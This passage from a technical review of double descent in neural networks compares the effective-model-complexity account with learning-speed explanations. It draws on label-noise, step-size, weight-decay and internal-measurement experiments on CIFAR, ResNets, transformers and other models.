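A training procedure includes the architecture, the optimizer and the number of epochs, so training the same network for 10 epochs and for 1,000 epochs counts as two procedures. Suppose the first can fit up to 5,000 images and the second up to 80,000. The effective model complexity (EMC) then passes 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, at some point between epochs 10 and 1,000. The number of weights is the same at every epoch, so it cannot be used to predict when the test error will peak.

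Their hypothesis, for a training set of $n$ examples, has three parts:

- If the EMC is sufficiently smaller than $n$, any change to the procedure that raises it lowers the test error.
- If the EMC is sufficiently larger than $n$, any such change also lowers the test error.
- If the EMC is close to $n$, such a change may lower the test error or raise it.

More training can therefore do harm only while the EMC is close to $n$, which is where the peak should be.

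In "Deep Double Descent", Nakkiran et al. call their hypothesis about effective model complexity informal. They have no principled way to choose the training-error threshold $\varepsilon$ and use 0.1. They cannot yet specify how far the complexity must be from the number of training samples $n$ to count as "sufficiently" smaller or larger. The width of the critical interval around $n$ depends on the data distribution and the training procedure in ways they do not fully understand. They also limit the hypothesis to "natural" distributions and procedures without defining "natural".

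The choice of $\varepsilon$ matters when labels are wrong. With 20% label noise, a network that recognizes every object correctly must still fit at least half of the wrong labels to reach 10% training error. With 10% label noise, the same network has 10% training error without fitting any wrong labels. So $\varepsilon=0.1$ corresponds to quite different stages of memorization in the two cases, and predicting a peak "near the threshold" is imprecise in both.

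The best evidence for the hypothesis is that the peak in test error moves when the threshold moves. Label noise, data augmentation and additional training examples all make a training set harder to fit, and each shifted the peak towards larger networks. In the runs with different optimizers and schedules, the point in training at which test error peaked also moved with the point at which the network fitted its data.

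The evidence from training time is weaker than it looks. A smaller step size slows everything the network learns, so it would delay both the fit to the training data and the peak in test error even if the peak had another cause, such as the unequal learning speeds that Heckel and Yilmaz propose.

Nakkiran and colleagues also offer an intuition for the peak. A model at the threshold can fit the training set in effectively only one way, so fitting even a few wrong labels ruins its predictions on other inputs. A larger model can fit the same data in many ways, and stochastic gradient descent tends to find one that fits the wrong labels without doing much damage to other predictions. To check this, they trained groups of five networks, each with its own random draw of wrong labels, and combined each group's predictions by vote. Voting helped most near the threshold, as expected if predictions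 there depend heavily on the particular labels.

That experiment varied the size of the model, and the intuition is harder to apply to training time. A large network has many exact fits available from the first epoch. "Only one way to fit" would have to mean only one that training can reach in the time allowed, and it is not obvious why a network that had reached a bad fit would then move to a good one. OpenAI, where some of the work took place, called the mechanism an important open question in its summary of the results.

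### With and without wrong labels

The appendix to the study lists which settings showed a peak in test error. Condensed, the results are:

| Data and network | Wrong labels | Peak along model size | Peak along epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, five-layer, gradient descent | 0% | No | No |
| | 10%, 20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, five-layer, Adam | 0% | Yes | Not tested |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0% | No | No |
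| | 5% | Yes | Not tested |
| | 10%, 15%, 20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 0% | Yes | No |
| | 10%, 20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-100, five-layer | 0% | Yes | No |
| Translation, transformers | 0% | Yes | No |

Nakkiran and colleagues trained transformers, the architecture behind most language models, to translate from German to English and from English to French. Their original table lists 19 settings in which they looked for epoch-wise double descent. They found it in all 11 with added label noise and in none of the eight without. Model-wise double descent appeared in six of the nine settings with clean labels and ordinary training.

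These results are hard to explain with a single quantity. On CIFAR-100 with clean labels, a ResNet can cross the threshold either by growing wider or by training longer, but the test error peaks only when it grows wider. Something besides the EMC must affect whether there is a peak. The clean runs may have had a peak too small to notice, since OpenAI's summary describes the peaks without added noise as smaller and easy to miss.

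Stephenson and Lee looked for small peaks in the test error by training ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with between 0 and 10% of the labels wrong, averaging ten runs for each combination of width and noise. They avoided CIFAR-100 because its original labels are more ambiguous. With no added noise, the test error fell steadily at every width. At 2.5% noise, a slight peak appeared, about as high as the random jitter of the curve. At higher noise levels, the peak was strong in the standard network and in a wider one with $k=92$. Networks with $k=4$ and $k=32$ showed little or no double descent at any noise level.

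This agrees with the lower noise threshold in their linear model. The model also predicts that the effect disappears again in very large networks, but they did not observe this, possibly because even their widest network was too small.

Stephenson and Lee see a conflict between the lower threshold and the EMC hypothesis, which they read as implying double descent at every noise level. Taken literally, the hypothesis allows the error to rise near the threshold but does not require it to. Clean-label runs without a peak therefore do not refute the hypothesis, but they show that it cannot be used to predict when a peak will occur.

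### Noise as a stand-in for a task that is too hard

Nakkiran and colleagues believe that double descent is fundamentally due to misspecification, a mismatch between the true rule and the functions the model can represent, rather than label noise. In their view, adding wrong labels is just a convenient way to increase the mismatch.

They support this with a thought experiment. Suppose a fixed but very complicated formula decides which images get a wrong label and which label they get. Anyone who knew the formula could predict every label, so the labels contain no randomness, and the best possible classifier does as well as on the original task. But if the networks cannot detect the formula, training goes exactly as it would with random labels, and the test error has the same double descent.

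The argument shows that the labels need not be random, because structure that a network cannot learn can have the same effect. The clean CIFAR-100 runs suggest, however, that ordinary photographs with correct labels often contain too little of this structure. The linear model of Pezeshki and colleagues is a concrete version of the idea, in which the signal that the model has not yet learned acts as noise.

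*Forget Me Not* (2025) reports that during the second descent, late in training with label noise, most of the examples that a network newly fits have correct labels. The test images that it newly gets right are often different from those it got wrong while the test error was rising. So the network appears to be learning useful but hard patterns while it memorizes errors, as well as repairing the damage from the wrong labels.

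### Which minimum is lower

Stephenson and Lee found that the amount of label noise affects which minimum of the test error is lower. In the standard ResNet18, the second minimum was lower than the first when 2.5 to 5% of the labels were wrong. For the wider network, the range was 2.5 to 7.5%. At 10%, both networks still had a clear second descent, but the first minimum was lower. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the second minimum was lower at 10%. They trained with Adam, whereas Stephenson and Lee used stochastic gradient descent, so the range probably depends on the training procedure.

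*Deep Double Descent* also states, as a corollary of its hypothesis, that early stopping helps only networks that can barely fit their data. Stephenson and Lee's runs at 10% are counterexamples, because the wider network had more capacity than it needed to fit its data and still reached its lowest test error at the first minimum.

Some definitions of epoch-wise double descent require performance after the second rise to exceed the first peak. *Instance-dependent Early Stopping* (2025) also requires some label noise, usually a small amount. Its proposed method stops training on individual examples instead of stopping the whole run. On CIFAR-100 with 10% of the labels wrong, the method saved computation without losing accuracy.

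As in Stephenson and Lee's linear model, a patience rule tends to return the worse model only at intermediate noise, here a few per cent of wrong labels. Practitioners rarely know the share of wrong labels precisely enough to tell whether their data falls in that range. It is safe to save the checkpoint at the first minimum, keep training and compare it with later ones, but this gives up the time that early stopping saves.

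Wrong labels in the validation set add a further difficulty. Suppose a share $p$ of them are wrong, chosen at random in the same way as in the training set. If the true error on CIFAR-10 is $e$, the expected validation error is

$$p+\Big(1-\tfrac{10}{9}p\Big)e .$$

This is linear in $e$, so on average the minima stay at the same epochs. But with $p=0.2$ every rise and fall shrinks to 78% of its true size, which makes a shallow second descent harder to distinguish from random fluctuations. Human labelling mistakes tend to follow patterns, such as confusing similar classes, and could distort the curve in other ways.

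### Particle collisions, time series and customer support

Physicists have since found the effect in data without added wrong labels. Vigl and Heinrich (2025), in *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data*, trained small transformers on simulated jets, the sprays of particles that emerge from high-energy collisions. The networks had to predict a jet's momentum perpendicular to the beam from the tracks its particles left in the detector. When the larger networks were trained on 40,000 jets for up to 4,000 epochs, their test loss fell, rose and fell again. The second descent began once the network had memorized the training set, as the EMC hypothesis would suggest, but the loss never fell below its first minimum.

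A target can be partly unpredictable even when its labels are clean. Tracks record only charged particles, so two jets with the same tracks can have different momenta, and the network cannot distinguish that difference from noise.

Vigl and Heinrich also trained a plain three-layer network to sort simulated collisions into four classes, one from a hypothetical supersymmetric process and three from known ones. Large versions of this network showed epoch-wise double descent when trained on 7 million events in their natural, very unequal proportions, but not when trained on 800,000 events divided equally among the classes. Vigl and Heinrich suggest that the imbalance changes how fast the network learns different features.

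Their comparison cannot establish this, because the dataset's size changed along with its balance. At the same batch size, an epoch on the larger set also contains almost nine times as many updates. A run with 800,000 unbalanced events would help separate these causes. The curves also show the loss, which can rise even if no more events are misclassified.

Epoch-wise double descent also occurs in forecasting models trained without added noise. In *Deep Double Descent for Time Series Forecasting*, Assandri, Heshmati and colleagues (2023) took three published transformers that normally train for at most 10 epochs with a patience of 3, and raised both limits to 1,000 in most runs. For one of them, Autoformer, the validation loss on exchange rates rose from below 1 to above 2 by about epoch 100, then fell below its earlier minimum. In other runs, the loss fell a second time without reaching its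 first minimum, or was still rising at epoch 1,000.

Longer training improved FEDformer, the most accurate of the three models, on about 62.5% of its benchmarks. This result doesn't isolate the effect of a second descent, because the step size schedules also differed. The original runs shrank the step size exponentially throughout, while Assandri and colleagues held it constant after epoch 5, so their later epochs could change the weights much more. But longer training sometimes made the results much worse. On exchange rates, Autoformer's test error fell for two of the four forecast lengths and rose for the other two, in one case from 0.509 to 1.08.

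A second descent can also fail to appear. Sharma, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *From Gradient-Boosted Trees to Deep Recommenders*, describe replacing the system that recommends products during customer-support conversations at the software company Intuit. Their network overfitted early, and they wondered whether this was the first half of a double descent, so they trained a version with 37 million weights for 200 epochs, with 15% of the labels wrong and no regularization. Its validation score, which measures how well it ranks suitable products above unsuitable ones, peaked at 0.743 in epoch 16 and fell to 0.290 by the end.

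Two hundred epochs is short compared with 4,000, but the training set had about 900,000 rows. With batches of 512, the size used in a related experiment, the run would have taken about 350,000 updates, not far below the 500,000 in many of the CIFAR runs. The test error might still have recovered later, but waiting for that would probably not have been worthwhile for a company deciding how long to train.

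The remaining recent cases come from diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) found the same three curves as the network grew wider: a steady fall, a U and a double descent. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) saw a double descent in the distance between generated and real images on CIFAR-10, but not in similar experiments on ImageNet. Neither study added wrong labels, so double descent does not always require label noise like that in the earlier CIFAR experiments.

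### Whether it matters in practice

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) doubt that double descent deserves so much attention for its own sake. They class it as an edge case, a surprising behaviour that seldom appears in real applications. They argue that we should no longer expect to see it with suitable regularization, which may be why studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size generally don't report it. *Two Speeds of Learning* similarly notes that researchers usually need unusual training recipes to induce clean, extreme forms of double descent over training time.

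The CIFAR experiments partly support this view. Most used no explicit regularization, and all the epoch-wise cases had deliberately added label noise. But the effect also appeared in a run with weight decay, although Nakkiran and colleagues had not tuned the strength of the decay to remove the peak. ResNets on clean CIFAR-100 showed model-wise double descent even when the researchers picked the best epoch for every network.

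Jeffares and van der Schaar mainly discuss double descent along model size, and they count early stopping among the forms of regularization that remove it. The objection has a more basic problem for training time, where early stopping removes the second descent only by ending the run before it occurs. If the second minimum would have been lower, the practitioner gets a worse model without knowing it. Nobody knows how often this happens in practice, because ordinary training runs end too soon to show it. Stephenson and Lee found a better second minimum at noise levels of a few per cent, which are not implausible for labels collected by hand.

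Jeffares and van der Schaar still credit research on double descent with several methods that have wider uses, including Heckel and Yilmaz's separate step sizes for different layers, a measure of complexity that distinguishes between training and test inputs, and a framework for studying the gap between training and test error. They also credit it with prompting researchers to reconsider memorization and the bias-variance tradeoff.

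Some researchers object to explanations that fit one curve and predict nothing else. To illustrate the danger, they count the prime numbers among a network's rounded weights and show that this count tracks test performance in an example of double descent. Any quantity that changes at the right moment can look like a cause. The effective model complexity (EMC) hypothesis is better because it predicts that the peak will move when the training set becomes harder to fit. An account based on learning speeds predicts instead that changing the step sizes of the right parts of a network will remove the peak.

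## Experiments that change how fast parts of a network learn

In an ordinary training run, many things change together. While an image classifier's test error is rising, its training error is approaching zero and it is memorizing wrong labels. Either of these, or something nobody recorded, could be connected with the rise. An experimenter can change one part of the procedure, leave the rest alone, and see whether the peak in test error changes. This gives better evidence about causes than recording the same curve again. But a change to a network rarely affects only one thing, and most of the doubts about the experiments below concern what else changed.

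### Slowing the final layer of a five-layer network

Heckel and Yilmaz tested their explanation on the five-layer convolutional network that Nakkiran and colleagues had used, trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong. They first needed to know which part of the network learns fastest. For this they computed the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of sensitivities of the predictions to the weights, at the start of training and decomposed it as

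$$J=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top .$$

Each $u_i$ is a pattern of predictions across the training examples, and $v_i$ is the direction the weights must move to produce it. In the linear approximation, the network learns pattern $u_i$ at a speed proportional to the square of the singular value $\sigma_i$. Some entries of $v_i$ belong to the convolutional layers and the others to the final layer. Since $v_i$ has length 1, the squared lengths of these two pieces add up to 1, and each gives the share of its layers in learning the pattern.

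The large singular values belonged mostly to the final layer. At the standard width, that layer has only about 5,000 weights, or 0.3% of the total. Heckel and Yilmaz concluded that it learns faster than the convolutional layers. (The introduction to their paper states the reverse order, but the measurement and the experiment both treat the final layer as the fast one.)

They then trained the network again with a smaller step size for the final layer only. The double descent disappeared, and the lowest test error was below that of the original run. They show both results as curves but don't state the step sizes or the errors in the text.

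The lower minimum is the more informative result. As in linear regression, making the fast and slow parts reach their best points at the same time should improve the best model as well as smooth the curve.

### Slowing the later half of ResNet-18

Heckel and Yilmaz trained ResNet18 using stochastic gradient descent with a step size that started at 0.1 and decayed as the inverse square root of the number of updates. They report that the final layer and the last two of the four residual blocks learned faster than the rest, though they show no Jacobian measurement for this network. After a few epochs, they cut the step size for these layers from 0.1 to 0.0001, and the double descent again disappeared.

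This intervention was much larger than the first. The last two blocks and the final layer make up about half of the layers, but they contain about 94% of the weights in a standard ResNet18 because the later blocks have more filters. Cutting their step size by a factor of 1,000 nearly freezes them. So the experiment shows that the double descent depends on the later layers continuing to train at something like their normal speed. It is weaker evidence that the cut made the early and late layers learn at the same speed.

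### What else a smaller step size changes

Reducing the step size of every layer would mostly stretch the test-error curve along the time axis. A peak that used to come at epoch 100 might come at epoch 10,000, after recording has stopped, and so seem to have disappeared. But stretching the curve doesn't lower its minimum, so a general slowdown can't by itself explain why the early-stopped models are better. A smaller step size also reduces the random variation in stochastic gradient descent, which might explain part of the improvement.

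Slowing only one part too much is harder to rule out. In the two-feature regression example, with equal signal in both features and $\sigma^2/n=2.25$, the excess risk has a first low of 3.31 at step 14 and a second of 3.38 at step 616. Suppose we reduce the step size of the fast feature:

| Fast feature slowed by | First low | Peak | Second low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.31 at step 14 | About 4.07 near step 80 | 3.38 at step 616 |
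| A factor of 44 | 2.25 at step 616 | None | None |
| A factor of 1,000 | 3.23 near step 700 | About 3.81 near step 3,200 | 3.38 near step 13,900 |

Slowing the fast feature by a factor of 44 matches the two speeds and gives the full improvement. Slowing it by a factor of 1,000 makes it the slower of the two, and the double descent returns much later in training. Someone who stopped recording at step 3,000 would see a U-shaped curve with a slightly better minimum than before, and might conclude that the speeds now matched.

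The ResNet18 curves extend to roughly 1,000 epochs. If the later layers learned 1,000 times more slowly after their learning rate was cut, a change that used to take ten epochs would take 10,000, so the curves can't rule out another rise and fall in test error after the last recorded epoch. That possibility matters for the causal claim, though it may not matter to a practitioner who will never train for that long.

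As with the two-layer network, different step sizes can lead to a different solution. For example, suppose a linear model has two weights, both starting at zero, and a single training example with inputs $(1,1)$ and label 1. With equal step sizes, gradient descent ends at weights of 0.5 and 0.5. If the second weight has a step size 80 times smaller, it ends at about 0.99 and 0.01. Both solutions fit the example exactly, but for the new input $(1,0)$ the first predicts 0.5 and the second about 0.99. Slowing the final layer of a large network may likewise lead to a better fit, regardless of its effect on timing.

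A network with most of its weights nearly frozen may be less able to memorize wrong labels. It could then fail to reach the interpolation threshold in the time allowed, and the complexity account would suggest that double descent disappears for that reason. Heckel and Yilmaz plot the training error for both networks, which could show whether this happened, but they don't discuss whether the slowed networks still fitted the wrong labels.

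Two further control runs would help test the learning-speed account, one that slows every layer by the same factor and one that slows only the supposedly slow layers. Heckel and Yilmaz report neither for their convolutional networks. If the account is right, slowing the convolutional layers of the five-layer network should widen the gap in learning speed between its parts and make the double descent more pronounced or delay the second descent.

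### Removing slowly learned features from the images

Stephenson and Lee changed the data instead of the step sizes. In their linear model, the second descent comes from informative features that the model learns slowly, and these are the directions in which the inputs vary least. If something similar happens in a deep network, deleting those directions from the training images should remove the second descent.

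They used principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions in the data and ranks them by variance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, one for each pixel and colour, and therefore 3,072 components. The largest ones describe broad areas of light and colour, while the small ones add finer detail. Stephenson and Lee kept only some of the largest components in the training images, left the test images unchanged, and trained ResNet18 with ten random seeds for each setting. (Their text gives 10% wrong labels for this experiment and the caption of the figure 20%.)

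The test error showed double descent when all components were included. Removing more of the small components weakened the effect, and keeping only the 100 largest eliminated it. Those 100 account for 90% of the variance, but the network classified the test images markedly worse without the others.

Even with 100 components, the network could still fit the modified training set, so a loss of capacity does not easily explain the missing double descent. This makes the experiment useful evidence against the complexity account, because if crossing the threshold were enough to produce a peak, one should have appeared here too.

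The deletion blurred the training images but not the test images, and this mismatch probably caused part of the extra error. Testing on equally blurred images would separate the effect of the mismatch from the effect of losing useful detail. A generally higher error could also hide a modest peak. A deep network also may not learn low-variance components slowly. Stephenson and Lee acknowledge that convolutions and nonlinearities transform the inputs, which can change the order in which a network learns features.

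### Training the last layer to the end at once

Their second intervention kept all the features. If double descent depends on the order in which a model learns things, then jumping to the end of training should remove it. No formula gives the final weights of a whole deep network, but one does exist for the last layer if the earlier layers stay fixed. Stephenson and Lee proceeded as follows:

1. Train the network in the usual way for $t$ epochs.
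2. Record the numbers that the last layer receives for every training image, and collect them in a matrix $\Phi$ with one column per image.
3. Replace the weights of the last layer with $Y\Phi^\top(\Phi\Phi^\top)^+$, where $Y$ holds the centred labels and the plus sign denotes the pseudoinverse, a generalization of the matrix inverse.
4. Measure the test error of the resulting network.

Stephenson and Lee tested the replacement on ResNet18 with between 0 and 40% of the labels wrong, again averaging ten seeds. It removed epoch-wise double descent in every case where it had occurred. It also gave a lower test error than standard training when some labels were wrong, but with clean labels the difference was smaller than the variation between seeds. They attribute the gain to the slow second descent in standard training, which takes very long to reach the error that the replacement reaches immediately.

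The last layer has already finished training, so delaying its later changes can't explain this result, an advantage over the step-size experiments. Accuracy did not fall, so damaged images can't explain the absence of double descent either.

But the replacement changes the loss as well as the timing. The formula gives the least-squares solution, which is not where ordinary cross-entropy training would end. It matches cross-entropy training only in the limit where the labels are smoothed so heavily that each target is spread almost evenly over the classes. With only 512 inputs and 50,000 examples to fit, the least-squares layer also has little room to memorize errors on its own. In linear regression with independent noise, such a fit would absorb only about 1% of the noise variance. The real layer can absorb more, because the earlier layers have trained on the same wrong labels and may already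 have separated the mislabelled images. Still, part of the improvement may come from the last layer being more robust to noise, rather than from the change in timing.

The two groups of experiments are also awkward to reconcile, because Heckel and Yilmaz removed the double descent by slowing the last layer, while Stephenson and Lee removed it by bringing the same layer quickly to its final state. Heckel and Yilmaz consider the later layers fast, but Stephenson and Lee cite earlier studies in which the representations in the early layers settled quickly while the final layers kept learning and memorized noise.

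Both descriptions could be true at different times. The Jacobian at initialization predicts which weights will have the most influence early on, and a layer that starts fast may also keep changing for a long time. Both interventions disrupt the normal timing between the last layer and the layers below it, so both support the view that this timing matters. The descriptions differ on which part overfits first and which part later reduces the error.

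### Weight decay

Weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, should matter under either account. A strong penalty makes the training labels harder to fit, which lowers the effective model complexity. In a linear model, it also keeps the slow directions from ever being fully learned.

Nakkiran and colleagues varied the weight decay for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels and found another double descent. As weight decay became weaker, the test error fell, rose and fell again. This fits their hypothesis, in which weaker weight decay, a larger network and longer training all raise the same quantity.

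Pezeshki and colleagues mapped the test error of ResNet18 against both the penalty and the training time. They trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels wrong, using Adam with a step size of 0.0001 for 1,000 epochs. Three slices through the map look like this:

| Weight decay | Test error over time | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Falls without a later rise | The network learns fast features but does not overfit them |
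| Intermediate | U | It overfits fast features and cannot learn slow ones |
| Weak | Double descent | It eventually learns both |

The map for their linear model with $\kappa=100$ has the same three regions. In that model, a penalty $\lambda$ acts roughly like a limit of $1/(\eta\lambda)$ on useful training time. A strong penalty cuts off the double-descent curve before the error rises, an intermediate one cuts it off during the rise, and a weak one leaves the curve almost complete.

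The same map is just as easy to describe in terms of complexity. With strong decay the network never comes close to fitting the wrong labels, with intermediate decay it only just fits them, and with weak decay it has more capacity than it needs to fit them. Nakkiran and colleagues' small, medium and large ResNets gave the same three shapes. So the map shows that weight decay and training time interact, but it doesn't favour either explanation.

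### Double descent as the penalty varies

Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Regularization-wise double descent*, extended their earlier explanation to weight decay. In the linear model with independent features, the contribution of feature $i$ to the excess risk has the same form as for early stopping, but with the ridge filter factor $f_i=\sigma_i^2/(\sigma_i^2+\lambda)$:

$$V_i(\lambda)=(1-f_i)^2\,\sigma_i^2\theta_i^2+f_i^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n} .$$

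Each $V_i$ is U-shaped as the penalty weakens, and a sum of such curves can have two minima. The best penalty for a single feature is

$$\lambda_i=\frac{\sigma^2/n}{\theta_i^2},$$

which does not depend on the variance of the feature. For the two-feature example, it is 1 for the fast feature and 0.0225 for the slow one. With these separate penalties, the excess risk is 2.25, the same as with the best separate step sizes. With one penalty for both features, it has two equal lows of about 3.27 and a peak of about 3.48 between them. Early stopping gives a much higher peak of 4.07 for the same data, because the filter factor of gradient descent changes more abruptly than that of ridge.

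In the five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, the test error after training to convergence also had two lows as the penalty weakened. These were about equally good, unlike the two lows over training time. ResNet18 showed a similar pattern as the penalty varied. The equal lows in the two-feature example depend on the choice of signal and noise, so its resemblance to the networks may be a coincidence. Yilmaz and Heckel also found a weaker double descent as the penalty varied for the five-layer network on CIFAR-100 with no added label noise, where Nakkiran and colleagues had found none over training time.

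The effects of varying the penalty and varying training time differed even more clearly in a two-layer network. When Yilmaz and Heckel trained the network to convergence on noisy data from a linear rule, its error showed double descent as they varied the penalty. Without a penalty, the same network showed no double descent over training time. A heavier penalty on the second layer removed the peak and lowered the best error.

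This result is hard to reconcile with a single measure of complexity that determines where all the peaks appear. Under such a measure, weakening the penalty and training for longer should both carry the network across the threshold, yet only one of them produced a peak. The result doesn't show that learning speeds are the cause, because the networks in the penalty experiment had all finished training. The paper's explanation is that parts with different scales respond differently to the same penalty. It has no theorem for the network itself. The paper argues that the lazy-regime approximation fails wherever the penalty is strong enough to have an effect, so the proof technique it used for early stopping isn't available.

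In the five-layer network with 20% wrong labels, combining weight decay with early stopping gave a much lower test error than either alone. Tuned weight decay removed epoch-wise double descent, and early stopping removed the double descent that appeared as the strength of weight decay varied. This strength matters, since Nakkiran and colleagues also saw epoch-wise double descent in a run with untuned weight decay. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, 2021) also reports that a well-tuned squared penalty can mitigate double descent in neural networks.

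Yilmaz and Heckel also varied the dropout probability in the five-layer network, and the test error had a single minimum, at 0.4. Varying the strength of a regularization method can therefore change how closely a network fits its data without producing a second descent, at least over the range they tested.

### Comparing the two explanations

The complexity account and the learning-speed account make different predictions about several of these experiments:

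| Case | Complexity account | Learning-speed account |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the peak | Near the point where training can just fit the data | Between the times at which fast and slow parts are at their best |
| Model that can never fit its data | No second descent | Second descent possible |
| Separate step sizes that match the speeds | No specific prediction if the model still fits its data | Peak disappears and the best error falls |
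| More than two descents | Not expected, since complexity crosses the threshold once | Possible if several parts learn at different speeds |

The position of the peak is the best evidence for the complexity account, but it distinguishes that account from the learning-speed account less well than it seems to. With 20% of the labels wrong, a network that recognizes every object can reduce its training error below 20% only by memorizing wrong labels. If its fast parts do the memorizing, the harm they cause will peak at about the time the training error approaches zero. The learning-speed account then also predicts a peak near the threshold, but not one caused by the threshold. Adding more wrong labels or more data augmentation delays both the peak and the approach to zero training error.

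Models that can't fit their training data provide a sharper test between the accounts. Heckel and Yilmaz's 700-feature regression showed that a second descent doesn't require a model to cross the threshold, but this is weaker evidence about image classifiers. Test error fell steadily in the ResNets that were too small to fit the noisy CIFAR-10 labels. A second descent in an under-parameterized image classifier would be much stronger evidence that crossing the threshold isn't necessary.

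Heckel and Yilmaz produced more than two descents in a two-layer network with 250 hidden units. They trained it on 100 examples with a lot of noise and 50 features whose scales decreased geometrically. Giving each layer its own step size removed the extra descents and lowered the best error. Crossing a complexity threshold once can't easily explain several peaks. But the extra descents appeared only in a particular range of noise levels, and the pair never saw them in standard networks on CIFAR-10.

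The layer-wise experiments are the only ones in which researchers used the learning-speed account to choose an intervention for a deep network and got the result they expected, including a lower best error. Their results are good evidence that the layers' relative learning speed matters. They can't refute the complexity account, which allows a peak near the threshold but doesn't require one.

For the same reason, Stephenson and Lee go too far when they call their last-layer replacement, strictly speaking, a counterexample to the hypothesis of Nakkiran and colleagues. It does show that passing the threshold isn't sufficient for a peak. Elsewhere they describe an "apparent tension" and call for more work to decide between the two views.

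The explanations can be combined, and for image classifiers the combination seems most plausible. Effective model complexity explains roughly when a network starts to memorize a given set of wrong labels, and therefore why the peak moves when the labels become harder to fit. Differences in learning speed explain why the error can fall again, since a useful part of the network is still improving after another part has overfitted. They also explain why changing the learning speed of a few layers can remove the peak without changing the data.

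The combination still doesn't specify which parts are slow or what they learn during the second descent. It also requires the slow parts to keep learning after the training error is close to zero, when the gradient may be small. The experiments with step sizes and with the last layer conflict on whether the later layers learn early or late. Resolving this conflict requires measurements during training, because the Jacobian at initialization only predicts how training will begin.

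## Measurements inside networks as the error rises and falls

Researchers have saved networks at many points during training to see what they are learning when the test error changes direction. They measured how much the predictions depend on the training sample, how the networks treat correct and wrong labels, and how useful their internal features are.

### Bias and variance over the epochs

Heckel and Yilmaz estimated the bias and variance of their five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong. Such an estimate needs several networks trained on different samples of the data. The variance rose throughout training, while the bias fell, rose and fell again, much like the test error. (One sentence in Appendix B of their paper swaps the two, but the main text and the figure caption agree on this version.)

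In double descent over model size, the bias usually keeps falling as networks get larger, while the variance rises to a peak and then shrinks, which produces the second descent. Over epochs, the variance never shrank, so the second descent had to come from a better average prediction. This is good evidence that the two kinds of double descent have different causes, at least in this network. It also fits poorly with the intuition of Nakkiran and colleagues that a network past the threshold fits wrong labels in a less harmful way. If that were the main change, the network's predictions should depend less on which labels were wrong, so the variance should fall.

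The measurement doesn't match Heckel and Yilmaz's formula for linear regression either. They write that the sum of the individual bias terms might not decrease, but in the formula it falls at every step. The network's average prediction got worse for a while, and the formula has no term for whatever caused this.

Zhang, Wu and Xiong (2021), in *Optimization Variance*, report nearly the opposite result. They split the zero-one loss, which counts mistakes, into bias and variance, and found that only the variance moved with the test error over the epochs. The choice of loss may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose two networks both classify a photograph as a frog, one with 60% confidence and the other with 95%. Their predictions differ under squared loss but agree under zero-one loss. As networks become more confident, their output probabilities could differ more even as their answers agree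 more often. Computing both decompositions for the same networks would test this.

### Correct labels first, wrong labels later

Arpit and colleagues reported in 2017 that networks learn simple patterns before they memorize individual examples. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives as a reason for early stopping the similar finding that networks tend to fit correctly labelled data before mislabelled data. Li and colleagues' theorem on early stopping under label noise describes the same order for tightly clustered data.

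Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-Wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, followed this process for much longer than most studies. They trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong, using Adam with a step size of 0.00001, a tenth of the value in Nakkiran and colleagues' ResNet runs. At each checkpoint they measured the loss separately on correctly labelled images, on mislabelled images with their assigned labels, and on mislabelled images with their original labels.

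| | Seven layers | Five layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 14.4 million | 9.2 million | 3.7 million |
| Length of training | 100,000 epochs | 1,000,000 epochs | 1,000,000 epochs |
| Learns only correct labels until | Epoch 100 | Epoch 100 | Epoch 300 |
| Test loss afterwards | Rises until about epoch 7,000, then falls | Levels off | Rises |

By the end of training, all three networks had fitted the correct and wrong labels about equally well, but only the largest had a second descent, so fitting the wrong labels was not enough to produce one. A perfect fit wasn't needed for the second descent to begin either, because the largest network's test loss started falling again while its training loss could still improve.

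Kubo and colleagues describe their three networks as matching the large, medium and small models of Nakkiran and colleagues, but the match is loose. In the earlier study, the smallest networks could not fit the noisy labels and improved steadily, while the medium ones overfitted. In Kubo and colleagues' study, the smallest network fitted the labels and overfitted, and the medium one levelled off. All three of their networks have far more than the roughly 500,000 weights at which Belkin and colleagues would expect the threshold, and they differ in depth as well as size. The comparison therefore shows that a network can pass the threshold without recovering, but not which property of the largest network allowed it to recover.

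Fitting wrong labels also disturbs what a network has already learned. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, tracked which correctly labelled training images a ResNet18 had classified correctly in each of the previous eight epochs. After the test error passed its minimum, more than half of the correctly labelled images had been misclassified at least once in the previous eight epochs, so the harm extended beyond a few difficult images near the mislabelled ones. Once the test error stopped rising, the predictions became more stable again.

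### How the networks store the wrong labels

Two frog photographs, one labelled "frog" and the other "truck", start out looking alike to a network. To fit both labels, it has to treat them differently somewhere between input and output. Kubo and colleagues looked for the layer where this happens. For each true class $c$ and layer $l$, they averaged the activations (the outputs of the layer's units) over the correctly labelled images and separately over the mislabelled ones. They then calculated the cosine of the angle between the two averages:

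$$\mathrm{CS}_c^{(l)}=\frac{S_{\text{clean}}\cdot S_{\text{noisy}}}{\|S_{\text{clean}}\|\,\|S_{\text{noisy}}\|}.$$

A value of 1 means the two averages point in the same direction. The similarity fell during training, most in the layers nearest the output. In the two larger networks, the two averages began to separate around epoch 1,000, when the loss on the wrong labels started to drop steeply. In the smallest network, the separation began around epoch 30,000 and stayed weaker.

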